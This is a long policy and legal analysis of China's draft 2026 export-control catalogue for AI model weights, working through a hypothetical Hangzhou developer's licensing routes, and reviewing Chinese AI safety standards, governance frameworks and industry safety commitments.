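Training the model took about 14 percent of the computation needed to reach the threshold in the first test. With the same number of active parameters, reaching it would have taken about 278 trillion training tokens, nearly seven times as many as the company used. It is unclear whether the draft also counts failed runs, later rounds of training and the computation used to produce artificial training text. Even if including these doubled the model's total, it would be 2.9 × 10²⁵, less than a third of the threshold.

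The model's parameter count alone brings it within the draft's scope. The threshold applies to all of a model's parameters, and 2.4 trillion is 20 percent above it. If the draft became final unchanged, the company would need a licence to send the weights to a foreign customer. The draft's thresholds already affect the company through the interim duty to register exports of the listed technologies.

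The company can't avoid the test by compressing the files. Storing each parameter in half a byte instead of two bytes would shrink the weights from 4.8 terabytes to 1.2, but wouldn't change the number of parameters. Removing parameters would work, but the company would have to delete more than 400 billion of them, or about 17 percent, for instance by cutting the experts that the model uses least. This normally makes the model somewhat worse, although further training can recover part of the lost quality.

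### Where real models fall

The draft names no models, but press reports give parameter counts for several likely candidates. *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026) puts Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max above 2 trillion. Rong also puts both above 2 trillion, along with Baidu's ERNIE 5.0.

| Model | Reported parameters | Reported access to weights | Tests it appears to meet |
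| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | Over 2 trillion | Open | Parameters |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Over 2 trillion | Open version exists | Parameters |
| ERNIE 5.0 | Over 2 trillion | Closed | Parameters |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | Open | Top ten, according to Rong |

Neither report gives training computation, so that test requires an estimate. Training on 40 trillion tokens takes 10²⁶ operations only if about 417 billion parameters are active for each token. That would be 26 percent of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's parameters, but large mixture-of-experts models typically use a much smaller share. If 5 percent were active, training on 40 trillion tokens would take 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations, and even 100 trillion tokens would take only 4.8 × 10²⁵. All four models are therefore probably below the computation threshold, unless one of them used an unusually large training set or activates a much larger share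 of its parameters.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is 400 billion parameters short of the size threshold and probably well below the computation threshold, so its place in the top ten may be the only reason the draft would cover it. Rong doesn't say which ranking that judgement is based on. Whether the draft covers the model makes little practical difference for the published version, since anyone can already download it, but it would matter for an unreleased successor of the same size.

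ERNIE 5.0 is the clearest example of a model the draft would restrict. It is above the size threshold, and Rong points out that it does not qualify for the exclusion for technology already in the public domain because it is a closed model. Baidu would therefore need a licence to install it on a foreign customer's own computers.

### Size without computation

The parameter test penalises sparse models. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, so training one with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens would take 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations, more than six times the computation used to train the Hangzhou model. The dense model might well be more capable, but it would fall just below the computation threshold and far below the parameter threshold. It would need a licence only if it ranked in the top ten or met one of the data tests.

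Chinese developers have a particular reason to build sparse models, because US export controls limit their access to the best chips and a sparse design gets more out of a given amount of computation. A threshold on total parameters therefore affects the design they use to cope with the chip shortage.

A size threshold also fails to distinguish early checkpoints from the finished model. A copy of the Hangzhou model saved on the first day of training already has 2.4 trillion parameters, although it can barely form a sentence. A file of the model's random starting values, saved just before training, has the same number. If the entry applies to every checkpoint of a model above the size threshold, the company would need a licence to export a nearly useless file. A computation test would handle this better, because it could count only the operations performed before the company saved the copy.

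The parameter test is easy to check. An inspector with access to the files can count the parameters in minutes, whereas checking computation requires training records that a company could lose or falsify. Total size also affects capability somewhat, since experts that are inactive for one token still store knowledge that the model can use for others. These advantages support using size as a first filter, but not treating it as equivalent to a computation threshold, which a sparse model may miss by a factor of seven.

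The test could also change how companies design models. A developer that wanted to avoid licences could stop at 1.9 trillion parameters and spend more on training. It could also train a smaller model on its largest model's answers, a method called distillation. The smaller model might keep much of the ability that interests the state while falling below both numerical thresholds.

A computation threshold has similar problems in borderline cases. If a company trains another developer's open model a little further, the draft would need to say whether the original training counts. Counting it would require the company to know how much computation the other developer used, but otherwise a tiny amount of extra training could produce an apparently new model below the threshold. The United States faced comparable difficulties in January 2025, when it chose 10²⁶ operations as the threshold for controlling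 closed weights in a rule that it abandoned before companies had to comply. Yuyuan Tantian contrasts that rule, which treated destinations differently, with China's attempt to set quantifiable standards for the technology itself.

### A ranking that changes

The top-ten test comes closest to measuring what a model can do, but a company needs to know which ranking applies. Some public rankings are based on people's choices between two anonymous answers, and others on models' scores on fixed sets of problems. A model can be fifth on one and fifteenth on another, especially if it is much better at programming than at conversation.

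The result also depends on whether the ranking counts models or developers. If each version of a model counts separately, one company with four strong versions can push three competitors' models out of the top ten. If first place in a narrow skill such as speech recognition were enough, the test could also cover small models that are not frontier systems.

Rankings change as companies release new models. Suppose the Hangzhou company's next model has 1.5 trillion parameters and ranks ninth when the company signs a contract with a foreign customer in March. By the time it delivers the weights in May, two better models have come out and its model ranks eleventh. The company would need a licence if the signing date counts, but not if the delivery date does. A model could also rise into the top ten between the two dates if the ranking's publisher added questions that suited it.

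An unreleased model has no public rank, though its export may matter most to the state. The company could run the published tests itself and compare its scores with those of other models. The scores would depend on how many attempts it gave the model and how long it let the model reason, so two honest teams could disagree about whether the same model ranks in the top ten.

The moving threshold has the advantage that a model no longer meets the test once it falls out of the top ten, so controls relax as its technology becomes ordinary. The numerical thresholds stay the same until the ministries revise them. The ministry has promised to remove outdated technologies from the catalogue, as Wallstreetcn reports, but only one revision came in the five years between the August 2020 and July 2025 editions. Models with 2 trillion parameters could become ordinary much sooner than that.

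The ministries could fix most of these problems and give companies a clear answer by publishing a list of covered models, or by naming one ranking and one date each quarter. An official list would also show which Chinese models the state considers most valuable or dangerous, which may be a reason not to publish one.

### Proving what data a model learned from

A company can prove its model's size from the files, but proving that the model was not trained on important or core data is much harder. The Hangzhou company's 40 trillion tokens came largely from the web, where someone may have posted survey results, infrastructure plans or health records without permission. The company may not have noticed them, because nobody can read that much text and a search program finds only the kinds of data it was written to find.

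If a finished model reproduces a restricted document word for word, that document, or copies of it, was probably in the training set. A model that doesn't reproduce the document may still have been trained on it, because models memorise unevenly. An official could therefore use such a test to show that important data went into a model, but the company could not use it to show that none did.

As with data transfers, an authority may also classify a category as important data after a company has trained a model on it. The company cannot reliably remove the data's influence from the model, and training a new one without the data would cost about $19 million on the earlier assumptions. A sensible rule would judge the training set by the classifications in force when the company used it. The opposing argument is that the harm from a leak depends on what the recipient can extract now, however the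 data was classified at the time of training.

The share of important data is also harder to calculate when a company trains on another model's answers, a practice called distillation. If the Hangzhou company used 2 trillion tokens written by a model whose training included important data, those answers might contain traces of it. Counting all 2 trillion as important data would put the share at 5 percent and rule out the reported exception, but counting none would let companies easily avoid the data entries through distillation. Neither method would measure the actual risk well, because some answers might repeat restricted facts while most contained nothing sensitive.

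The company's best protection is a record, made during training, of its sources, the dates when it collected them, the filters it applied and a cryptographic hash of each file. The hashes would let the company show later that it had not replaced the files. The record would also let the company answer an official who asks about a particular dataset, and calculate a percentage in whichever unit the final catalogue uses. It wouldn't prove that every document was harmless.

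### Whether the catalogue is final

The comment period ran from 16 October to 15 November 2026. No final catalogue appears to have followed by 5 December, so the proposed bans and licence requirements are not yet in force. A three-week gap is normal, since the ministries took about six and a half months to turn the draft of 2 January 2025 into the edition of 15 July 2025, and about a year to finish the 2023 revision. At a similar pace, the final version would appear between late April and October 2027, although the ministries could act faster if they considered the matter urgent.

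The thresholds may change before then. Comments led to narrower entries on new technologies in the 2023 revision, and the parameter test is an obvious candidate for similar narrowing because it covers models with such different amounts of training. If the ministries raised the parameter threshold to 3 trillion, the Hangzhou model would meet neither numerical test, and the company would need to know where the model ranked and what data had gone into it.

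## Sending weights abroad, releasing them, or selling the company

The draft catalogue would require a licence to export the Hangzhou model because of its parameter count, but the company can reach foreign users without exporting it. MOFCOM said in press answers on 16 October 2026 that the central question is whether restricted technology leaves China. The same model can therefore need no filing, a simplified licence or a full one, depending on where its files go.

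### Ways to reach foreign users

The last column assumes that the draft becomes final unchanged and that the model falls in the restricted class, not the banned one.

| Route | Until the final catalogue takes effect | Under the final catalogue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| API, app, website or hosted software, run from China | Probably nothing | No licence |
| Small model on a user's device | Probably nothing | No licence |
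| The company's own servers abroad | Registration if a foreign company receives ownership or a licence | Licence, probably automatic |
| A customer's servers abroad | Registration | Ordinary licence |
| Licence or sale of the technology | Registration | Ordinary licence |
| Sharing with a foreign company in the same group | Registration | Licence, automatic in some cases |
| Open release of unpublished weights | Registration, judging by the first cases | Automatic licence |
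| Weights that are already public | Nothing | No licence |

With hosted access, the weights stay on the servers in Hangzhou. AsiaOne reported that officials discussed limiting foreigners' access to the most advanced Chinese models in the summer's talks, but the draft is more lenient on hosted access.

The exemption covers the hosted service but not sending the weights abroad to run it. If the company copies its weights to a data centre in Frankfurt to give European users faster answers, the copying is an export, even though those users still have only hosted access. MOFCOM's answer also mentions only services based on "restricted" models. A model trained on core data would be in the banned class, and a developer that wanted to offer it to foreigners should ask the ministry first, even if the servers were in China.

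The exemption for "lightweight" models on users' devices is more surprising, because the user receives the weights. If the Hangzhou company distilled its model into a version with 4 billion parameters, the files would take up 2 gigabytes at half a byte per parameter, and a determined phone owner could copy them. The ministry presumably accepts this because copying such a small model would give someone little of the original's ability. It has not said how large a lightweight model can be. A version with 200 billion parameters would take up 100 gigabytes and run on an expensive workstation, which is arguably also a user's device. The exemption is also hard to reconcile with the draft's data tests, which apply to models of any size.

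A company that runs a restricted model in its own cloud abroad would need a licence, but MOFCOM says automatic licensing can apply because the risk is fairly easy to control. The ministry does not define "own cloud", but elsewhere in its answers it refers to computing centres that Chinese companies build and operate themselves. Machines that the Hangzhou company owns and keeps in a rented hall in Singapore would probably qualify. Chips rented by the hour from an American cloud provider are less likely to qualify, because the provider controls the machines that hold the decrypted weights.

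Installing the model on a customer's servers abroad needs an ordinary licence, because MOFCOM expressly treats local deployment abroad as a technology export. For the same reason, a company would have a weak argument that it can avoid the licence by selling a sealed server with the weights inside, even though MOFCOM says that products made with listed technologies are outside the controls.

The clearest cases are licensing and selling the technology, which the draft treats as exports if the weights are restricted. A licence lets the recipient use the weights while the Hangzhou company keeps ownership, whereas a sale also transfers ownership.

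Corporate groups get no general exemption. The ministry's test depends on where the technology goes, so sending weights to a wholly owned subsidiary in Singapore is an export, just as sending them to an unrelated company there would be. Automatic licensing may be available if the subsidiary runs the group's own computing centre, or if the transfer is for joint research that uses foreign resources. Permissions on the weight store also help determine whether routine work needs a filing. A researcher in the Singapore office who can only query the model has hosted access, but one who can download a checkpoint can export it by doing so.

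### Interim registration

The registration duty already applies, unlike the draft's licence requirements, and will last until the revised catalogue takes effect. The exporter files the registration and has to decide for itself whether its technology matches one of the draft's entries, though MOFCOM says companies can consult the two ministries about problems.

Under Announcement No. 48, four kinds of transaction require registration:

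1. The exporter transfers ownership of the technology abroad, for example by assigning intellectual property.
2. The exporter licenses technology in China for use abroad.
3. The owner or actual controller of technology in China becomes a foreign entity.
4. MOFCOM expressly requires registration, by a notice or similar means.

The third trigger can apply even if no file leaves Hangzhou, because a foreign buyer of the company would gain control of the weights. The first two would not apply if the company placed weights on its own machines in Singapore without involving a separate foreign company, because it would neither transfer ownership nor license anything. The final catalogue would cover that transfer, so a cautious company would ask MOFCOM or register anyway.

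The exporter registers on the ministry's online platform for technology trade before exporting. It gives basic information about itself and the recipient, the destination, the technology and its intended use, and the expected value of the deal. One form can cover several technologies that go to the same recipient at the same time, but other exports should in principle have separate forms. A developer that sends a foreign partner a new version every month might have to file 12 forms a year.

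The duty also covers exports that a company had begun but not completed by 16 October. Suppose the Hangzhou company had agreed to make 12 monthly deliveries of weights to a customer in Singapore, starting on 1 September. It would have made two before the announcement. The other ten would need registration, though it is unclear whether one form would cover them all.

Registration is not a licence. The announcement tells exporters to register first, but it does not describe an official decision, a waiting period or a penalty. MOFCOM says it wants to understand demand for exports and guard against potential risks. In Red Star News's *技术出海迎来精准管控* (2026), Liu Xinyu, a partner at the law firm King & Wood Mallesons, describes registration as closer to a preliminary step in a formal compliance review. Either way, officials learn of the deal early enough to object under some other power. A company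 that has registered can't assume it would get a licence for the same deal later.

The older duty to register contracts for unlisted technology continues alongside the new one and covers most large models. The exporter must register the contract with the commerce authorities within 60 days after it takes effect. Registration does not affect the contract's validity.

### The ordinary licence

The State Council's regulations on technology imports and exports require two approvals for restricted technology, one before the parties negotiate and one after they sign.

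The exporter first applies to the commerce authorities, usually at provincial level. They review the application with the science authorities and have 30 working days to decide. They consider national security as well as China's trade, industrial and technology policies. If they approve, the exporter receives a letter of intent valid for three years. Until it receives the letter, the exporter may not hold substantive negotiations or make binding promises to a foreign party.

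After signing a contract, the exporter applies for the export licence by submitting the letter of intent, a copy of the contract, a list of the technical materials and proof of both parties' legal status. The authorities have 15 working days to check that the contract is genuine and decide whether to grant the licence. The contract takes effect on the day they issue it.

The two stages add up to 45 working days, or nine weeks, plus negotiation and any public holidays, which is a long time when a model can fall several places in the rankings over a summer. The required order is also awkward, because a bank in Singapore is unlikely to discuss a price before trying the model. The Hangzhou company could let the bank try it through an API while the first application is pending, since hosted access is not an export.

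For weights, the list of technical materials should identify each file by version and cryptographic hash. Otherwise the company and the authorities may later disagree about whether a licence for the March version of a model covers a version retrained in June. A retrained model has the same architecture and size but different weights, and it may be much better at tasks that concern the reviewers.

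An exporter that skips the licence can receive a warning, lose its illegal gains and pay a fine of one to five times those gains. If the Hangzhou company earned 30 million yuan from an unlicensed deal, it could lose the 30 million and pay up to another 150 million, compared with a maximum of 10 million yuan under the cybersecurity and data rules. In serious cases, prosecutors can bring charges such as smuggling, illegal business operations or leaking state secrets, and the people responsible may also face an exit ban under Decree No. 841. An unlicensed open release may earn nothing, so a fine based on gains works poorly there, and the authorities would probably have to rely on the separate penalties in the Foreign Trade Law.

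MOFCOM says that the catalogue does not target any country, but the destination may affect how easily an exporter gets permission. The ministry promises more help for exports needed for capacity-building, technology sharing and joint rule-making among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, an international body that China proposed in 2025. It has not said whether these exports would get automatic licences or only faster handling.

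### Published weights and new open releases

The draft's controls would not cover technology that has already entered the public domain through open release, academic papers or similar means. A company that wants to publish restricted weights for the first time would still need a licence, though Caixin reports that it could use automatic licensing.

Liu told Red Star News that the earlier rules were rather vague about open release. The draft specifies that publishing controlled technology to the world counts as exporting it, so a company may not publish export-banned technology at all. If the Hangzhou company had trained its model on core data, it could not avoid the export ban by giving the weights away.

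In the draft, "public domain" covers published material even if it is still under copyright. Rong points out that DeepSeek published the complete weights of V4-Pro under the MIT licence, which lets people use and modify the files freely but leaves the copyright with its owner. That model counts as public under the draft. The exclusion covers only what the developer has published, so an unreleased checkpoint or the training code could still be restricted.

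Fine-tuned versions are harder to classify. A Chinese company could take an open model with more than 2 trillion parameters, train it further on its own material and offer the unpublished result to one foreign customer. If the company stores its changes in an adapter, it can at least separate the new weights from the public ones. If it has changed all the weights, an official could reasonably treat the result as a new model that meets the size test.

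It is also unclear whether the exclusion for public technology covers leaked weights. If a thief posts the Hangzhou weights online and thousands of people copy them, the technology is public in practice. But the announcement's examples, open release and academic papers, are both things a developer does on purpose. The ministry also has good reason to resist extending the exclusion to thefts, because a company could then escape the controls by staging a leak.

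Under automatic licensing, as MOFCOM describes it, a company can export almost as soon as it reports the export. Automatic licensing would also cover making chips at foreign factories and taking part in international standard-setting. Liu says the ministries have signalled a presumption of approval but have not issued detailed rules. The ordinary procedure would not work for an open release, which has neither the signed contract nor the information about a foreign party that the procedure requires. In the detailed rules, the ministries will have to specify what replaces these documents, how quickly an official must act and whether the official can refuse.

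If the ministries adopt the draft unchanged, publishing restricted weights will be easier than supplying them to one foreign customer. The Hangzhou company would need an ordinary licence to install its model at a bank in Singapore but only an automatic one to publish it. Once the weights were public, the bank could download them without any licence. MOFCOM explains the lighter treatment as support for open-source innovation and international cooperation. The procedure for publishing would be shorter, but the company would lose its trade secret and most of the price it could charge for the files.

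### DeepSeek and MiniMax

The first known registrations came within a week of the announcement. Late on 22 October, Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another leading Chinese developer, had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing.

English-language reports made this sound more like a permit. AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) described the outcome as state approval. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (Stan, 2026) quoted a translation in which the companies "obtained" open-source and overseas licensing rights. The Chinese post says that the companies completed the registration formalities and the releases, and does not mention a decision by officials. Officials may also have consented informally, but the published rules do not require it.

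Cailian Press's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* (2026) adds that MiniMax's registration covers both open release and licensing abroad, for some models it recently released and some it is about to release. The inclusion of recently released models is a little puzzling, because weights that were already public did not need registration. MiniMax may have registered unpublished versions that it wanted to license, or models that it published just after the announcement, or it may have just been cautious.

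Neither company is known to have named the models or said whether they met the draft's thresholds. It is also unknown how long each registration took and what conditions, if any, officials attached. Stan notes that the companies did not immediately respond to Reuters and that her outlet had not independently verified the post. Yuyuan Tantian's commentary was also meant to show that China was not closing its doors to AI exports.

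The cases are still useful evidence of how developers treat open releases under the second trigger. It mentions licensing technology for use abroad, and a company could have argued that publishing files for anyone to download is different, but two leading developers apparently registered open releases anyway. The founder of an AI start-up that sells to foreign businesses told Cailian Press that small companies had previously had to judge the limits for themselves and had often held back from foreign business. The two registrations give such companies an example to follow, but most of its details are missing.

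### The Manus case

Before the draft catalogue, the Chinese government had used other means to undo a large AI deal, Meta's purchase of Manus. Manus makes an AI agent of the same name, which attracted wide attention in spring 2025. According to Rong, the company moved its headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore that summer. In December, Meta announced that it would buy Manus for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion and build the agent technology into Meta's products.

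Chinese ministries opened an investigation less than two weeks after the deal became public. In January 2026, the commerce ministry said it would examine whether the purchase complied with the rules on export control, technology trade and outbound investment. In April, the planning agency's office that reviews the security of foreign investments prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to cancel it. Manus announced in August that it had ended the arrangement with Meta and become independent again.

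The January statement pointed to export and outbound investment rules, but the April decision came from the office that reviews foreign investment into China. The public account of the decision doesn't cite a particular article. The most likely basis is the 2021 measures on foreign investment security review, which cover direct and indirect investments in China. If the Singapore parent still owned Chinese companies, Meta invested indirectly in China when it bought the parent. The measures also let the office order an investor to dispose of shares or assets and restore the situation before the deal.

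This basis would be weaker for a company that had moved all its business, staff and technology out of China. The authorities would then have to look at how the technology left. Rong reports that the Fudan Development Institute, a think tank at Fudan University, criticised Manus's approach as "bathing-style" expansion, in which a company washes off its Chinese origin before selling itself to a foreign buyer. Interim registration applies earlier in such a plan: a Chinese developer that assigned listed technology to a new parent company in Singapore today would have to register the assignment, even if the same founders owned both companies and no buyer had appeared.

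The Manus case is only indirect evidence about weights, because the company was known for its agent software rather than a large model of its own. But it does show a limit of the government's remedy, since an order to cancel a purchase can return the shares and the money but can't reliably remove files from the buyer's computers. If Meta had bought the Hangzhou company and copied the weights in January, and the government had cancelled the deal in August, Meta would have had seven months of use and might have kept a hidden copy.

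### Investment in both directions

The State Council's rules on outbound investment took effect on 1 July 2026, between the order against Manus and the end of the deal. According to Rong, these rules govern how Chinese AI companies move their people and ownership abroad, while the export catalogue specifies which technologies the state wants to control.

The outbound investment rules include a security review for some investments. Zhong Lun's *China's Export Control Landscape in the First Half of 2026* advises companies subject to the review to arrange compliance before they invest. It adds that liability under Article 28, which includes fines, is in addition to penalties under the Export Control Law, the Data Security Law and other statutes. Setting up a foreign subsidiary is an outbound investment even if the weights never leave China. A developer that set one up and sent it restricted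 weights could break both the investment rules and the export rules in one transaction.

Foreign investment in a Chinese developer is subject to the same review that stopped Meta. Investors in key technologies or important information technology have to report a deal beforehand if it would give them actual control. An investor with only 20 percent of the shares could have control if its voting rights or contract gave it a strong influence over the company's staff, finances or technology. A small passive stake would not normally have to be reported, but the July talks reported by RANE also covered limits on funding for AI start-ups, so a foreign investor might face questions about one too.

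Some large funding rounds avoid the problem because the investors are Chinese. Stan mentions a reported $15 billion investment in DeepSeek by Tencent and the battery maker CATL. Public listings are more complicated. Rong says Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong in the first quarter of 2027, which would let foreigners buy its shares. Ordinary share purchases would not trigger interim registration unless a foreign entity became the owner or actual controller of the technology. But Chinese companies often create an offshore parent before listing, and if that parent took ownership of the weights, the first trigger would apply even if the founders remained in charge.

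### A route for the Hangzhou model

Suppose the bank in Singapore wants to use the Hangzhou model but will not send its customers' data to China. The company could install the weights on the bank's servers, publish them, or run the model on its own machines in Singapore. The third option fits best because the bank gets a local service, the company keeps the files, and the transfer would probably qualify for automatic licensing under the draft. The company therefore sets up a wholly owned subsidiary in Singapore, which buys the machines, takes a licence to use the weights and sells the bank hosted access.

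The company would need to make these filings and checks:

1. **Outbound investment.** It files the plan for the subsidiary with the planning and commerce authorities, and checks whether the investment needs a security review.
2. **Interim registration.** Before copying anything, it registers the licence to the subsidiary under the second trigger. The form names the subsidiary as recipient and Singapore as destination, and describes the model, its use and the expected value.
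3. **Contract registration.** It registers the licence contract with the commerce authorities within 60 days after the contract takes effect.
4. **Data.** It confirms that no authority has classified the weights as important data. If one has, it needs the CAC's security assessment first.
5. **Export licence.** If the revised catalogue takes effect before the company finishes the transfer, it applies for an automatic licence. It does the same for later versions of the model.

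The fifth item could become urgent without warning. Duan and colleagues note that the 2023 catalogue took effect on the day the ministry published it. Copying the weights takes so little time that a catalogue change is unlikely to take effect during the first delivery, but it could delay later updates. If the company promises the bank a new version every quarter and the ministries have not yet explained how automatic licensing works, the company may miss a delivery through no fault of its own. The contract with the bank should allow for that delay.

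The subsidiary's licence should also forbid it from giving the bank a copy of the weights or administrator access to the machines, since either could turn the company's own cloud into a deployment for a customer. The licence should require the parent's consent before anyone sells the subsidiary. Otherwise, a foreign buyer would acquire a complete working copy already outside China, and the Hangzhou company might have to explain to the authorities why it had put the copy there.

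## Checking AI-specific rules and safety guidance

No Chinese rule written for AI expressly requires a developer to secure its weights. The binding rules apply to public-facing services and mainly concern their output. Some newer guidance treats capable models as dangerous, but it emphasizes testing models and filtering training data more than guarding the weights. The fifth check therefore adds almost nothing to the Hangzhou company's security duties until it launches a product.

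### The 2023 measures on generative AI

The CAC and six other bodies issued the provisional measures on generative AI services in July 2023. These are departmental rules, so they bind companies, but only those that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies and research institutions that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there. The measures don't apply to the Hangzhou company while its model is unreleased, and they still wouldn't apply if its only customer were the bank in Singapore. The exemption doesn't depend on how capable the model is.

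The measures would apply to the company if it offered a public chatbot. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reports that developers had registered 302 public AI systems by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year. It says registration resembles licensing and includes testing models for content, discrimination and other domestic concerns.

The measures do not mention weights. The closest provision is in Article 7, which requires providers to use data and foundation models from lawful sources. A rival that stole the Hangzhou company's weights and launched a chatbot with them would break this rule. The article does not require the Hangzhou company to prevent the theft.

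Article 19 could create a new risk to the weights. It lets officials inspect a service, ask how its algorithms work and require necessary technical and data support. Everyone involved in the inspection must keep trade secrets confidential, but if an inspector takes a copy of the weights, that copy also has to be protected. It would be safer for the company to offer supervised access on its own machines.

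The measures probably do not cover a developer that only uploads weights for others to download, because publishing files is not obviously a service that generates content. But a company that builds a public chatbot in China with those weights would have to comply.

HSF Kramer lists several other Chinese rules on AI, covering recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, the labelling of AI-generated content and, in a December 2025 draft, human-like companions. They all focus on how a service affects its users. The deepfake rules call for secure and controllable technical safeguards, but this is too general to create a specific duty to protect weights.

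### What the standards require

The main standard for these services is GB/T 45654-2025, in force since 1 November 2025. CSET has translated it under the title *Cybersecurity Technology* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025). The Chinese word *anquan* in its title can mean safety or security, and the translators mostly chose "safety" because the standard deals more with unforeseen problems than with deliberate sabotage.

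The standard's requirements don't mention weights or parameters, but several would help protect a model file. In the table below, "inference" means running a trained model.

| Requirement | Benefit for weights | Remaining gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate the training and inference environments | An intruder in the public service cannot easily reach the checkpoints | The inference system still holds a full copy of the model |
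| Monitor inputs for attacks and data theft | The company may notice attempts to extract information through questions | Someone with access to the files does not need to ask questions |
| Check the model regularly for backdoors, hidden behaviours that particular inputs trigger | The company may discover that someone has tampered with the weights | A well-hidden backdoor may pass the check |
| Audit development frameworks and code | The company may find flaws that would let an attacker in | A hostile update may arrive between audits |
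| Back up models | The company can restore a damaged model | Every backup is another copy to protect |

The most useful of these requirements is separating the environments, whose stated purpose is to prevent incidents such as data leaks and improper access. The company can use different physical servers or divide shared ones with virtual networks and access lists. The assessor checks only whether the two environments are separate, so the company could pass this item even if an engineer had left a third copy of the weights in an open storage folder. An MLPS tester should object to that copy.

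The standard's safety tests would also reveal little about how dangerous a stolen copy could be. They cover 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination, breaches of privacy and unreliable answers, but none is specifically about weapons or cyberattacks. An assessor could include questions about bomb-making under the risks of promoting terrorism or endangering national security, but the standard does not require this.

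The pass marks are also too lenient for dangerous knowledge. The assessor asks the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be free of the listed risks, so a model can give 100 unsafe answers out of 1,000 and pass. In a separate test, the model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse, so it can answer 15 out of 300 and still pass. These limits may suit rude or biased answers, but a single correct answer about making a pathogen more infectious could cause serious harm.

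GB/T 45654-2025 is a recommended standard, but according to its introduction it supports the registration of AI services, so a company that ignores it may struggle to register. The translators doubt how far the authorities can enforce its stricter parts, because competition in the Chinese industry is fierce and releases are frequent.

Like the measures, the standard doesn't cover a laboratory that offers no public service. It defines a provider as someone who offers generative AI through an interactive interface, a programming interface or similar means, so it probably doesn't cover a developer that only publishes files either. Its section on models that run on users' devices requires the provider to send out security patches, which a developer can't do for an anonymous person who downloaded the weights and runs them offline.

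Two companion standards cover the security of training data (GB/T 45652) and data annotation (GB/T 45674). More recently, TC260 circulated a draft practice guide on AI application security in January 2026, and an official interpretation of its ethics and safety guidelines for AI applications followed in May (TC260, 2026). None of these documents is a mandatory standard.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework

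The clearest official statement about stolen parameters is in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (September 2024), which includes a category for theft and tampering that covers a model's parameters and structure. The harms it mentions are mostly the owner's: lost intellectual property, leaked business secrets and unreliable results. It also advises developers to secure the training environment with network protections and encryption, which comes close to asking for weight security but is only advice.

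TC260 and China's computer emergency response centre released version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework on 15 September 2025, under the CAC's guidance. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares the first version to a declaration and the second to an instruction manual, with more than 30 measures covering the stages from research to use. Under these measures, developers should be able to return to an earlier version of a model, and operators should keep logs. Neither version of the framework is binding, and no version 3.0 appears to have been released by early December 2026.

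Version 2.0 gives much more attention to what other people could do with a model. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls it the first authoritative Chinese discussion of risks from open weights. The framework says open models make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'" and that a flaw in a base model can spread to versions others build on it. It also covers the loss of control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and loss of human control over AI.

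Its remedies vary in how well they would work once someone else has the weights:

- **Leaving dangerous material out of the training data.** The framework recommends this for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. It works even after a theft, because the thief gets a model that never learned the material. But a thief who has the missing documents can train the model on them, and the framework itself notes that extremists could get such knowledge from systems that look up documents while answering.
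- **Circuit breakers and "one-click control".** These let an operator stop a system in an emergency. They work on the Hangzhou company's own servers but not on a thief's.
- **Assessing how flaws spread from open models.** The framework says that developers and others should do more of this, without saying how. Sheehan and Singer find it unsatisfying as a response to malicious use, and it would not stop a criminal from training a sound model for a bad purpose.

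The framework is also meant to help regulators grade AI risks. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the framework has five risk levels, and TC260 is drafting a standard for grading. The grade depends on how intelligent the system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. An unreleased model scores low on the last two, even though someone who stole its weights could change how it is used, and how widely, within a week. To protect weights, a grading standard would have to consider what a thief could do with the model.

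Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn this guidance into binding standards and rules faster than the United States would. TC260 published a draft plan for AI safety standards only four months after version 1.0, and some of the planned standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in effect by October 2025. Sheehan and Singer also point out that control of political content has driven China's binding AI rules so far. The labelling standards support this view because labels are a form of content control, so they are weak evidence that the advice on weapons will become binding as quickly.

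### Promises by Chinese developers

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). The signatories included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu, MiniMax, Huawei and Tencent, but not Moonshot. They promised to have specialist teams red-team each model (attack it to find weaknesses) before releasing or updating it. They also promised to disclose each model's capabilities and limits and to take "appropriate safety measures" when releasing open-source models. The risks listed for study include bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots, but not weapons or cyberattacks.

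The commitments have no clause on weights. The companies promised to encrypt their operational data, control access to it and run regular penetration tests on their infrastructure. These measures would all help protect weights, but the operational data seems to be mainly business secrets, users' private information and documents that users upload.

The omission looks deliberate, because the Chinese text closely resembles an international one that does mention weights. The AI Seoul Summit (2024) commitments, which 16 companies signed that May, call for "robust security controls for unreleased model weights". Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, finds that the wording is sometimes identical and that there is good reason to think the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one. The Seoul signatories also promised to set thresholds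 for severe risks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. The Chinese text calls only for "realistic safety risk baselines". Singer suggests that firm limits may have seemed too restrictive when Beijing wanted to show that it welcomed AI.

Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign the Seoul commitments, which include a promise to secure unreleased weights. DeepSeek and Alibaba have not made that promise in either text.

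A revised version appeared in July 2025 under the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of Chinese research institutions. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes the changes as slight. The new text, *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), adds a promise to assess how people could abuse frontier AI and to prevent abuse in high-risk situations, but it still does not mention weights.

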